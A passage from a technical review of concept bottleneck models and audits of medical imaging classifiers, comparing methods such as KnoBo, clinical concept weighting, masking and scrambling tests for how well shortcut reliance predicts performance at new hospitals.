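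The final layer may have learned to compensate for the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses bone spurs in images from portable scanners, and the free values encode which scanner took the image. The final layer can then learn to raise the grade for portable scanners. If a radiologist corrects "bone spur" to "yes", the model raises the grade for both the spur and the scanner, and a correct grade becomes too high.

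L_int trains the model for the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but a busy expert will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested hybrid bottlenecks with 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, correcting the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 lowered the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss at some point rose above its level before any corrections.

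Adding a penalty for each single correction that raises the loss reduced this share to 51.4%. It also cut the average of the largest increases from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. Even 0.0054 is a small increase, and "harmful" here means any increase in average loss, so the 91.2% overstates the danger to someone using the model. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what determined the species, which is also when leakage can help a model most.

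### What concept accuracy can certify

The concept AUROCs of the five models in the noise test differed by about 0.02, while their accuracy on fully corrected noisy images ranged from 24.3% to 90.4%. High concept accuracy on ordinary test data shows that the predicted concepts match the labels on similar inputs, but not that the detectors use the named property or that the final layer uses no other information.

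A stronger guarantee would need concept labels for individual images from the new setting, including combinations of concepts that were rare in training. The final layer would also have to learn from true concept labels and receive only a yes or no for each concept. If the detectors were still accurate under those conditions, and the relation between concepts and label had not changed, the model's accuracy should largely carry over. But the model could not use information missing from the concept list. With 22 bird concepts, the independent bottleneck misidentified the species of more than half of the birds before any shift.

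## Do clinical concepts make medical imaging models more robust?

Medicine should suit concept bottlenecks better than birdwatching does. Textbooks and journals describe which findings point to which disease, and hospitals hold huge numbers of X-rays with a radiologist's report attached. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, used both kinds of material to build KnoBo, a bottleneck for chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who trained 3,456 chest X-ray models.)

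### A bottleneck built from medical documents

KnoBo's concepts are yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" GPT-4 writes them from passages found by searching 5.5 million articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The first searches use the names of the diseases, and later ones use the questions GPT-4 has already written. Each question must be answerable from the image and must not name the disease. The team kept the 150 questions with the most accurate detectors.

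The team trained the X-ray detectors on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of images and reports from a Boston hospital. For each concept, a smaller language model labelled 2,000 reports by whether the finding was present. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict those labels from the image's embedding. The skin images had no reports, so the team used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to describe 56,590 of them.

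The last part is a linear layer from concepts to labels. For each pair of label y and concept c, a language model chooses a sign, s = +1 if the finding should count towards the label and s = −1 if it should count against it. Training then adds the penalty

L_prior = (1 / (N·N_C)) Σ |tanh(w) − s|,

where w is the weight for the pair, N the number of labels and N_C the number of concepts. The function tanh squeezes each weight into the range from −1 to 1. If s is +1, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.54 to the sum and a weight of −0.5 adds 1.46. A weight of zero adds 1, so the penalty also discourages the model from ignoring a concept, even one with little bearing on the label.

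The team first argued for adding medical knowledge by testing untrained networks. A linear classifier using features from an untrained vision transformer, a common type of image network, classified 30.7% of everyday photographs correctly, compared with 16.0% for one using raw pixels. The network's features did worse than raw pixels on X-rays (50.6% against 53.2%) and equally well on skin lesions. The team concluded that the design of these networks suits everyday photographs but not medical images. However, all the models in the main comparison had been pretrained on medical images, so this finding is a better explanation of why the team built KnoBo than of the comparison's results.

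### Ten reversed confounds

Yang and colleagues built ten confounded datasets, each with two classes and two groups of images. In training, each class comes entirely from a different group. For example, all the X-rays with fluid around the lungs might come from women and all those with collapsed lung tissue from men. The test set reverses the pairing. The X-ray confounds are sex, age, race, whether the patient was standing or lying down, and which of two public collections the image came from. The skin confounds are sex, age, skin colour, the part of the body, and whether the image came from Barcelona or Vienna.

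A model that used only the group would score 100% ID and 0% OOD. When the confound was the X-ray collection, the fine-tuned vision transformer scored 99.9% ID and 0.1% OOD.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The unconfounded figures come from ten other datasets with random splits. The linear probe again predicts the label, here from the pretrained transformer's features.

| Model | X-ray ID | X-ray OOD | X-ray unconfounded | Skin ID | Skin OOD | Skin unconfounded |
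|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| PCBM-h: KnoBo's concepts plus a residual path | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo: concepts chosen using the confounded data | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| LSL: trained on concepts, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
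| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

KnoBo had the highest OOD accuracy on both X-ray and skin images. Its published skin average is 70.5%, but the five separate skin results average 71.9%. The ranking is the same with either figure. KnoBo still did worse than guessing on two of the X-ray confounds, age (38.8%) and position (45.3%). The effect of age may be hard to remove because healthy older chests show some of the same signs as diseased younger ones.

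KnoBo's ID accuracy was 7 points below the transformer's on X-rays and almost 10 points below it on skin lesions. Some of that loss is harmless, since part of the transformer's ID accuracy came from the shortcut. On the unconfounded datasets, which give a fairer comparison, KnoBo was close to the linear probe on X-rays but 6.2 points below the transformer on skin lesions. The team attributes this gap to the smaller and poorer set of skin descriptions, which were written by GPT-4V rather than doctors.

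### Which part did the work?

PCBM-h uses KnoBo's concept list but adds a residual path that bypasses the concepts. Its OOD accuracy was within 1.5 points of the linear probe's on all ten datasets, so clinical concepts gave almost no protection when the model could also use everything else in the image. However, PCBM-h also differs from KnoBo in using CLIP-style similarity scores instead of trained detectors.

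KnoBo's overall score, the mean of unconfounded accuracy and the average of ID and OOD accuracy, depended heavily on its detectors. Replacing them with similarity scores lowered the overall score from 73.7 to 69.9 on X-rays, where the linear probe scored 68.4, and from 78.2 to 73.4 on skin lesions, where the linear probe scored 77.4. With weaker detectors, the same medically sensible list of concepts gave little or no advantage over the linear probe. Removing the penalty on the weights lowered the score by 2.0 points on X-rays and 0.1 on skin lesions.

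LaBo is also a bottleneck, but it selects the concepts that work best on the training data, which can include shortcuts. It beat the linear probe by only 4.1 points on the X-ray confounds, and it scored 8.6% against the probe's 27.1% when Barcelona and Vienna were reversed. LaBo also relies on similarity scores, so we can't attribute these results to its choice of concepts alone.

Language-shaped learning (LSL) comes close to the stricter control that Koh and colleagues' background test lacked. It trains on the same concept labels as KnoBo but does not require the model to base its prediction on them alone. Training moves an image's embedding towards the text of concepts present in the image and away from the text of absent ones. A linear classifier then predicts the image's class from the embedding.

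On X-rays, KnoBo improved on the linear probe by 28.1 points and LSL by 24.4. LSL beat KnoBo on the age confound, 53.8% to 38.8%. Most of the robustness to these X-ray confounds therefore seems to come from learning the concepts, and only a little from the bottleneck. The bottleneck helped more on unconfounded X-rays, where KnoBo scored 73.1% and LSL 67.0%.

The bottleneck looks more important for skin lesions, but mainly because of one dataset. On that dataset, where the two hospitals were reversed, KnoBo scored 77.5% and LSL 27.9%. On the other four skin datasets, they averaged 70.5% and 66.9%. LSL's embedding probably still contained plenty of information about the hospital, which the final classifier could use.

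KnoBo and LSL also had an advantage that has little to do with medicine, because both learned concepts from images outside the confounded datasets. A detector trained on the Boston reports could not learn that fluid around the lungs goes with being a woman, because that pattern existed only in the artificial training set. The other models had used the same outside images for pretraining, but without a label for each concept. A further control could be to train 150 detectors on the same reports for properties with no bearing on diagnosis. If a model using those detectors were equally robust, the medical content of the concepts would matter less than where the detectors had learned them. The small number of inputs is a less likely explanation, since KnoBo also beat linear probes restricted to the same number of features.

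KnoBo can work with much less outside supervision. Reducing the labelled reports per concept from 2,000 to 100 lowered its overall score on X-rays by only 1.6 points, to 72.1.

### Do experts' judgements pick the best concepts?

The team also built concept lists from other sources and had two medical students rate 30 concepts from each list on a scale from 1 (irrelevant to diagnosis) to 4 (mostly relevant). The accuracy figures in the table are averages of ID and OOD accuracy on the confounded datasets. StatPearls is an online medical reference.

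| Source of concepts | X-ray relevance | X-ray accuracy | Skin relevance | Skin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without documents | 3.83 | 72.9 | 3.93 | 78.4 |
| Textbooks | 3.70 | 72.0 | 3.80 | 77.5 |
| Wikipedia | 3.80 | 72.8 | 3.67 | 77.6 |
| StatPearls | 3.87 | 73.4 | 3.80 | 77.1 |
| PubMed | 3.70 | 74.3 | 3.83 | 78.3 |

On X-rays, the PubMed list had the highest accuracy but tied for the lowest relevance rating. On skin lesions, the two lists with the highest relevance ratings were also the most accurate. But all the ratings are close to the top of the scale and the accuracies differ by at most 2.3 points, so comparing five lists can't show whether relevance predicts robustness. The students also rated only the questions, and a relevant question can have a poor detector.

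Two of the questions they marked as irrelevant asked whether the lesion was on the extremities and whether it involved the face and scalp. In the dataset where the confound is whether the lesion is on the head or the extremities, the answer to either question would let the final layer use the shortcut directly.

In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for visual signs of each disease, then used BioViL, a medical counterpart of CLIP, to score how well each X-ray matched them. In one test, the normal X-rays used for training came from patients aged 16 or under and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over, and the test images reversed this pattern. A linear classifier on BioViL's image features classified 9.4% of the test images correctly. Post-hoc and label-free concept bottlenecks reached 13.7%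 and 32.9%, and the team's own bottleneck reached 50.7%. The team's bottleneck used similarity scores instead of trained concept detectors, so such scores can sometimes be enough to reduce a shortcut's effect.

On the age test, accuracy was 50.7% with GPT-4's concepts, 44.8% with descriptions written by radiologists, and 38.5% with concepts that GPT-4 had extracted from 100 real reports. Adding the negation of every GPT-4 concept, which tells a human reader nothing new, lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 41.3%. When sex was the confound, all the lists scored between 78.7% and 79.6%. A radiologist who compared the lists preferred GPT-4's for their style and broad coverage, so in this one case an expert's preference matched the accuracy.

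### Weighting concepts as a clinician does

A model can have the right concepts but weight them wrongly. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to correct this directly, so their study tests agreement with an expert on how much each concept matters as well as on the concepts themselves. A pathologist looked at 50 images of white blood cells and rated each concept's importance for recognising each cell type as high, medium or low. Granule colour, for instance, is important for recognising eosinophils, while cell shape is not.

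During training, the team set one predicted concept at a time to zero and measured the change in the probability of each class,

ΔY = |ŷ − ŷ(concept removed)|.

The training loss adds a penalty of |1 − ΔY| for concepts of high importance and ΔY for those of low importance, where ΔY is how much removing the concept lowers the predicted probability. If removing granule colour, a high-importance concept, lowers the probability of "eosinophil" from 90% to 50%, ΔY is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6, so training pushes the model to rely on the colour more. If removing cell shape, a low-importance concept, lowers it from 90% to 89%, the penalty is 0.01.

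The team tested the models on two outside collections of blood cell images, Scirep and RaabinWBC, which used different stains and imaging devices. They also trained skin disease models and tested them on DDI, which includes diverse skin tones and uncommon diseases. These are natural shifts, with no reversed confound. The clinical rankings raised the average F1 score in all 18 comparisons (six network designs on three outside collections), by 3.0 points on Scirep, 4.8 on RaabinWBC and 2.8 on DDI. Although the confidence intervals overlap in all but one comparison, gains in all 18 are unlikely to be due to chance.

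Pang and colleagues also tested whether ranking the concepts' importance at random would help. For one design, F1 scores on Scirep and RaabinWBC were 66.3 and 54.5 with ordinary training, 67.4 and 52.7 with random rankings, and 70.5 and 58.4 with the pathologist's rankings. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a clean test of whether expert knowledge helps, and here it did. But the gains were small compared with the drop in scores on RaabinWBC, where none of the blood cell models scored above 60, though all scored above 99 on cells from the original collection.

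The improvement did not replicate well. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reran the method on the same collections as a baseline for its own method. The table compares F1 scores without and with the clinical rankings for VGG16 with a linear final layer, a design both teams tested.

| Outside collection | Pang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
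|---|---|---|
| Scirep | 69.0 → 70.2 | 70.9 → 67.4 |
| RaabinWBC | 51.0 → 54.5 | 50.1 → 51.9 |
| DDI | 58.9 → 60.1 | 58.7 → 56.0 |

With another network, ResNet34, the rankings made no difference on Scirep, lowered the F1 score slightly on DDI and lowered it from 27.1 to 10.2 on RaabinWBC. The RaabinWBC model classified 16.7% of cells correctly, less than the 20% expected from guessing among the five types. He and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so single unlucky runs may explain some of these results. Even so, the rankings lowered performance in four of the six comparisons and clearly raised it in only one, with one tie, which is hard to reconcile with a dependable benefit.

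One reason clinical concepts can fail in a new laboratory is that cells may be stained differently. Cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, is mostly blue in the training collection and pink in RaabinWBC. A pathologist can allow for this difference, but a model that has learned to depend on blue cytoplasm will make mistakes even if it detects the colour perfectly. Training it to rely more heavily on colour could lead to more mistakes.

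Their own method turns off concepts that respond wrongly to the new images and doubles useful ones that respond too weakly. With four labelled images per cell type, it raised the VGG16 model's F1 score on RaabinWBC from 50.1 to 51.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20 images raised it to 78.3 but lowered accuracy on the original collection from 99.7% to 96.2%. For ResNet34, fine-tuning raised F1 from 27.1 to 72.6 but cut the original accuracy to 63.0%. If a laboratory can label 20 cells and no longer needs the model to work on the old images, fine-tuning will probably help far more than clinical rankings.

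In newer work, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, let a radiologist decide which diseases can cause which findings. The model then works backwards from the findings to the diseases. It computes the probability of a finding as

1 − (1 − λ) Π (1 − η),

where η is the chance that a given disease produces the finding, λ is the chance that something else does, and the product runs over the diseases present. If pneumonia produces opacities with probability 0.6, heart failure produces them with probability 0.5 and λ is 0.05, a patient with both diseases has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.81.

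With the radiologist's links, the model reached an AUROC of 0.797 for the diseases, compared with 0.763 when the same kind of model learned all its links from data. Both models used the same concept detectors, so the comparison isolates the expert's contribution unusually well. But the training and test images came from the same Boston collection as KnoBo's reports, so the result supports expert links on familiar data but doesn't show whether they would help at another hospital.

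### Reversed confounds and real hospitals

KnoBo's evaluation doesn't include a move to an unseen hospital either. When the confound is the hospital, both hospitals appear in training, and the test only swaps which class comes from which. (The X-ray detectors did have to work on other hospitals' images.) How the results carry over depends partly on how many new patients fit the pattern in the training data. If s is that share, and the images otherwise resemble those in the confounded dataset, then

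accuracy = s × (ID accuracy) + (1 − s) × (OOD accuracy).

The published OOD figures are for s = 0, where no new patients fit the old pattern. If group and label are unrelated at the new site, s is 0.5, and the X-ray averages become 56.8% for the fine-tuned transformer and 74.3% for KnoBo. If 90% of the new patients fit the old pattern, the transformer scores 88.7% and KnoBo 86.6%. The two models score the same when about 86% of patients fit the pattern for X-rays, or about 70% for skin lesions. KnoBo's published 41.8-point lead on X-rays is therefore its best case, although it would still lead comfortably wherever the shortcut had become useless.

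Real training data also contain exceptions, such as old patients with normal X-rays. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of such exceptions by making 10% of each class break the pattern. Accuracy on the reversed age test rose from 3.3% to 13.8% for an ordinary network and from 50.7% to 53.4% for their bottleneck, so a few exceptions did not remove the shortcut. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network was trained with a strong hospital confound but still did better than chance at a third hospital, in Indiana, because the old cue was missing there rather than reversed.

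Reversing a confound changes only the link between group and label, while moving a model to a real new setting can change several things at once. The reversal doesn't test how a model handles a new stain or scanner, which is where the blood cell models failed.

Some natural shifts do little harm. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight chest X-ray models on images from another institution and found that they did as well as radiologists or better. The comparison with radiologists helps account for how hard the new images are. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration* found little shift between MIMIC-CXR and X-rays from veterans' hospitals, except for one label, an enlarged central chest area. Where an ordinary model loses little accuracy, clinical concepts can do little to make it more robust, and they may lower accuracy by more than they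 help. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a review, cites a larger drop, in a model whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.66 on outside patients.

One of Yan and colleagues' tests, telling Covid-19 from other pneumonia, is closer to a natural transfer. The training X-rays of other pneumonia came from children aged one to five in Guangzhou, and the test X-rays of it came from the NIH collection. A model that had learned to identify pneumonia by recognising children's chests would call almost every test image Covid-19 and be right about half the time. The ordinary network scored 51.7%, the post-hoc bottleneck 51.1% and the label-free bottleneck 47.4%. The bottleneck with GPT-4's clinical concepts scored 62.4%, but still misclassified more than a third of the cases.

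## What do audits of medical imaging models show?

Most medical imaging models have no layer of named concepts, so finding out what they rely on requires an audit, which is an examination done after training. Audits support the prediction claim only if the cues they reveal account for how well models do on outside data, and the warning claim only if they reveal those cues before the outside results are known.

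### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Its score of 0.931 on Mount Sinai and NIH images combined is inflated because recognising the hospital helps when the two sets are pooled. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is therefore not good evidence that the network got worse in a new place.

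The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images did better in Indiana than networks trained only on Mount Sinai images (0.756) or only on NIH images (0.725), although with 39 pneumonia cases these differences could be due to chance. An auditor who learned that the network could recognise hospitals would have had good reason to distrust its score of 0.931, but might have been wrong to prefer a network trained at one hospital. Scoring the network separately on each hospital's images would have given a fair forecast without examining any cues.

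The team's artificial cohorts give clearer evidence that the hospital cue did harm. The table shows AUROCs for all five cohorts, which had the same overall pneumonia rate.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Training hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

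The better a network did at its training hospitals, the worse it did in Indiana. If the Indiana ranking were random, it would exactly reverse the training-hospital ranking 1 time in 120. Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray models showed the opposite pattern. A reversal would be expected if the networks differed mainly in how much they used the shortcut.

Reliance on a non-clinical cue can predict a drop in performance, at least when researchers have planted the cue. Finding and removing such a cue in an ordinary dataset is harder. The metal token was only one of the cues that identified the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

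### COVID-19 and the origin of the images

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network and trained it on two datasets. In the first, the COVID-19 images came from online sources, including figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from the NIH. In the second, both sets of images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from different collections and periods.

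DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks scored 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset each was trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. Simpler networks also scored lower on the other dataset, as did networks tested with a stricter label that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that show a patient's left or right side. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 in the negative image from about one in a million to about 50%. Nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a smaller effect. In the positive image, the marker swap lowered the estimate only from almost 100% to 98.8%, so the network must also have used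 other cues there.

This is good evidence of reliance, but the team looked for the cues after measuring the drop, so the cues help explain it but were not used to predict it. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut may still work at a new hospital. Their networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, and still do so on outside images. Some of their score on those images could therefore come from such cues.

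But a network can recognise a cue at a new hospital and still make wrong predictions from it. In the first dataset, the beam entered from the front in 40% of the NIH images and 26% of those from the collection that supplied the COVID-19 cases. In the Spanish dataset, it did so in 4.7% of the negative images and 58.1% of the positive ones. A network that learned the pattern in one dataset would tend to be wrong on the other, where the pattern is reversed.

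### Detectors that check the dataset

Checking the training data could reveal possible shortcuts earlier than auditing the finished model. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for two possible shortcuts, contrast and sharpness. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. Since none of the images showed disease, a network could tell the groups apart only by the alteration.

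Each detector then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. In the first, the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months, so a detector of contrast or sharpness should not have been able to tell them apart. The detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second, the team altered the positive images, and the detectors scored 1.00.

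The team also ran the detectors on other COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness detector scored 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these contained COVID-19 images from the Valencia region, but this time the negative images came from the same hospitals.

A classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on new COVIDx images but 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other datasets. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford data scored 0.78 on new images from the same source and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other datasets. The detectors had flagged COVIDx but not the Henry Ford data.

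The test gave the right result in both cases, but it was not blind. Zhang and colleagues chose the Henry Ford data partly because earlier work had shown that a model trained on them held up elsewhere. They also did not retrain the classifier on a version of COVIDx with contrast and sharpness equalised, so other differences between the dataset's sources may have caused much of the failure. Even without the test, a perfect score should have aroused suspicion, because a carefully built dataset gives 0.78 on the same task.

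### Counterfactual images of skin lesions

A saliency map can show that a classifier responds to a mole, but not whether the colour or the outline matters. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images instead. These are realistic altered versions of a photograph that show what would have to change for the classifier to give a different verdict. (TCAV also tests higher-level concepts, but DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, rejected it partly because of doubts that a single direction represents each concept well.)

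The team audited five classifiers that can separate melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research, and two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps. The team built the fifth to resemble the winner of a melanoma competition. For each classifier, they trained one image generator on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

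A generator turned each original image into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The generator's training discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's output. After the team removed pairs with obvious flaws, two dermatologists who did not know which version was which independently judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and listed the differences.

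The team counted an attribute as pointing towards malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one. For example, darker pigment would count if the malignant version had it in 60 pairs and the benign version had it in 20, but not if the split were 60 to 40. These counts are only a rough guide to how much the classifier relies on each attribute, because a subtle change that dermatologists seldom notice could have a large effect on its output.

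Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers. They usually treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. DeepDerm and the two apps also responded to irregular pigment networks in dermoscopic images, which dermatologists also use as a sign. But the audit also found cues with less obvious clinical value, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

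None of the five classifiers did well on DDI, the collection with diverse skin tones and uncommon diseases, which was the only test set known to be new to all of them. Five classifiers are too few to establish whether those that agreed more with dermatologists did better elsewhere. ModelDerm provides some evidence that they did. It was the only classifier that did not usually treat darker pigment as a sign of melanoma in dermoscopic images, and it performed worst on those images. However, it had trained on no dermoscopic images, which was already enough reason to expect poor performance. The competition-style classifier had trained on no ordinary photographs, yet it did better on them than the other four.

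### Hiding the relevant anatomy

Researchers can also remove the part of the image that a doctor would examine. A model that still performs well must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained and tested networks on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The team gave some networks the full images, others only the lungs, and others everything except the lungs. They hid or kept either the exact area of the lungs or a rectangular box around them.

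Without the contents of the box, networks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60. For all five conditions tested, networks trained on full images did better on test images with the lungs hidden than on test images showing only the lungs.

Some signs of disease lie outside the lungs. An enlarged heart remains visible when only the lung outlines are missing, and fluid can collect around the lungs. The team therefore asked a radiology resident to read masked images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without the lungs, so the networks were probably using cues that radiologists don't. But an image showing only two cut-out lungs is less like the images a network was trained on than one with dark holes in place of the lungs, so the test may underestimate how much the networks used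 the lungs in ordinary images.

The masking test gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A network trained on full images from Chákṣu, a collection of eye photographs, scored 0.68. Networks trained and tested on images without the disc scored 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, so they learned little of use from the rest of the image.

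On outside data, the full-image glaucoma network scored 0.65, close to its original score. The full-image chest X-ray networks fell to between 0.56 and 0.72 on NIH images, well below their scores on PadChest. The masking test had raised concerns only about the chest X-ray networks, so for both tasks it correctly indicated whether scores would fall substantially on outside data.

Sourget and colleagues also used images from the new sites to test the networks trained on masked images, and most did poorly. The results are weak evidence about how useful the relevant anatomy is, because the new images were unmasked. A network trained only on lungs was therefore tested on full chests as well as on a new hospital's images.

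A network can also rely on the right region but use the wrong feature within it. The network trained only on the optic disc scored 0.78 on Chákṣu. When the team slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the network's score rose to 1.00. The network seems to have treated a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone is not one. A saliency map would have highlighted the disc whether the network used its size or a real sign of glaucoma.

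### Estimating the drop without outside data

Ong Ly and colleagues' scrambling method estimates a model's AUROC on outside data, and the estimate can be checked against actual results. The formula takes the model's AUROC on familiar data and subtracts the amount by which a model trained on scrambled data scores above 0.5. Because it uses no outside results, it is closer to a real forecast than the other audits are. The team applied it to X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. The table gives AUROCs as published, and some estimates differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

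| Training data and outside test | Familiar data | Scrambled data | Estimate | Actual outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR, tested on NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert, tested on NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, tested on NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
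| MIMIC-CXR and NIH, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, is about 0.05. Using the score on familiar data as the forecast would give an average error of 0.17. The estimates also have a correlation of about 0.7 with the outside scores, whereas the scores on familiar data have a correlation of about −0.3. (The six X-ray rows at the top share datasets, so these are not eleven independent tests.)

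However, the outside scores all lie between 0.58 and 0.77, so guessing 0.70 every time would have given an average error of about 0.06, almost as small as the method's. Nobody could have known in advance that 0.70 was a good guess, but the comparison shows that the method is better at correcting inflated scores than at predicting which models will do somewhat better than others.

The ECG result also shows that the method may overestimate how much a network gained from shortcuts, because it measures how much a network could gain from them. A network could score 0.88 on scrambled recordings, so the formula attributes nearly all of the ordinary network's 0.90 to shortcuts. But the ordinary network could also use the shape of each heartbeat, and its outside score of 0.70 suggests that it did. Scrambling also preserves real signs of disease. Thickened heart muscle, one of the two conditions, often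 produces larger voltages, which remain after scrambling.

### Demographic information inside the model

Other audits look for information about patients in a model's embeddings. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combined more than 20 methods for doing this in one software package. With E for the embedding, A for an attribute such as sex and Y for the diagnosis, the package looks for signs that

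I(E; A | Y) > 0,

meaning that the embedding reveals something about the attribute that the diagnosis doesn't.

The team tested the package for false positives on artificial embeddings that contained no information about the attribute. Three of the methods wrongly detected the attribute every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed the false positives. On real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods detected sex in the CheXpert embeddings, and five or six did in the MIMIC-CXR embeddings. Without the three unreliable methods, these counts fall to between three and five of ten for CheXpert and two or three of ten for MIMIC-CXR.

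Cajas and colleagues did not test whether these counts predict accuracy at another hospital. They also caution that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it. Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray results for sex are an example.

Still, encoding may be useful for comparing models. Yang and colleagues found that the chest X-ray models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites, meaning that their error rates differed less between groups. Fairness on the original data was less reliable as a guide, since its correlation with fairness at new sites was sometimes negative. A plausible reason is that a model with little information about sex or race has less opportunity to use it, while a model with plenty may or may not use it, so low encoding would be more informative than high encoding.

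This is some of the better evidence that a model's internals can provide some information about its behaviour after a shift. However, it concerns fairness rather than overall accuracy, and it doesn't require the model to share any concepts with doctors, since a probe for sex needs only patients' recorded sex.

### Missing forecasts and unfamiliar biology

In most of these studies, the researchers already had the outside data when they audited the models. To measure hit rates and false alarms, auditors would need to examine many models, including some that turn out to be sound, and commit to a forecast for each before seeing the outside scores. An audit that finds that a network relies on hospital markers makes a more striking paper than one that finds nothing wrong, so published cases probably overstate how often models fail for such reasons.

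Audits could often raise false alarms. Many chest X-ray models encode a patient's sex, and the dermatology audit found questionable cues alongside clinical ones. If auditors flag every model with at least one dubious cue, they may flag nearly all of them, which would not help a hospital choose between them. Developers' own checks, by contrast, have sometimes been too limited. According to DeGrave, groups that built COVID-19 classifiers published only one to three saliency maps each, too few to be likely to reveal a serious fault.

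Auditors can also mistake real biology for a shortcut. DeGrave notes that networks can identify a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult, and that a later study could explain only part of this ability with features people had designed. A network might likewise find a sign of disease that doctors have not yet described. Familiar cues can also be hard to classify. Brown spots on the skin around a mole can be a sign of sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma, even though they look irrelevant to the mole itself. Auditors have to check whether the spots still predict melanoma in patients from other clinics to find out whether a classifier is right to use them.

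## Are models that resemble humans more robust?

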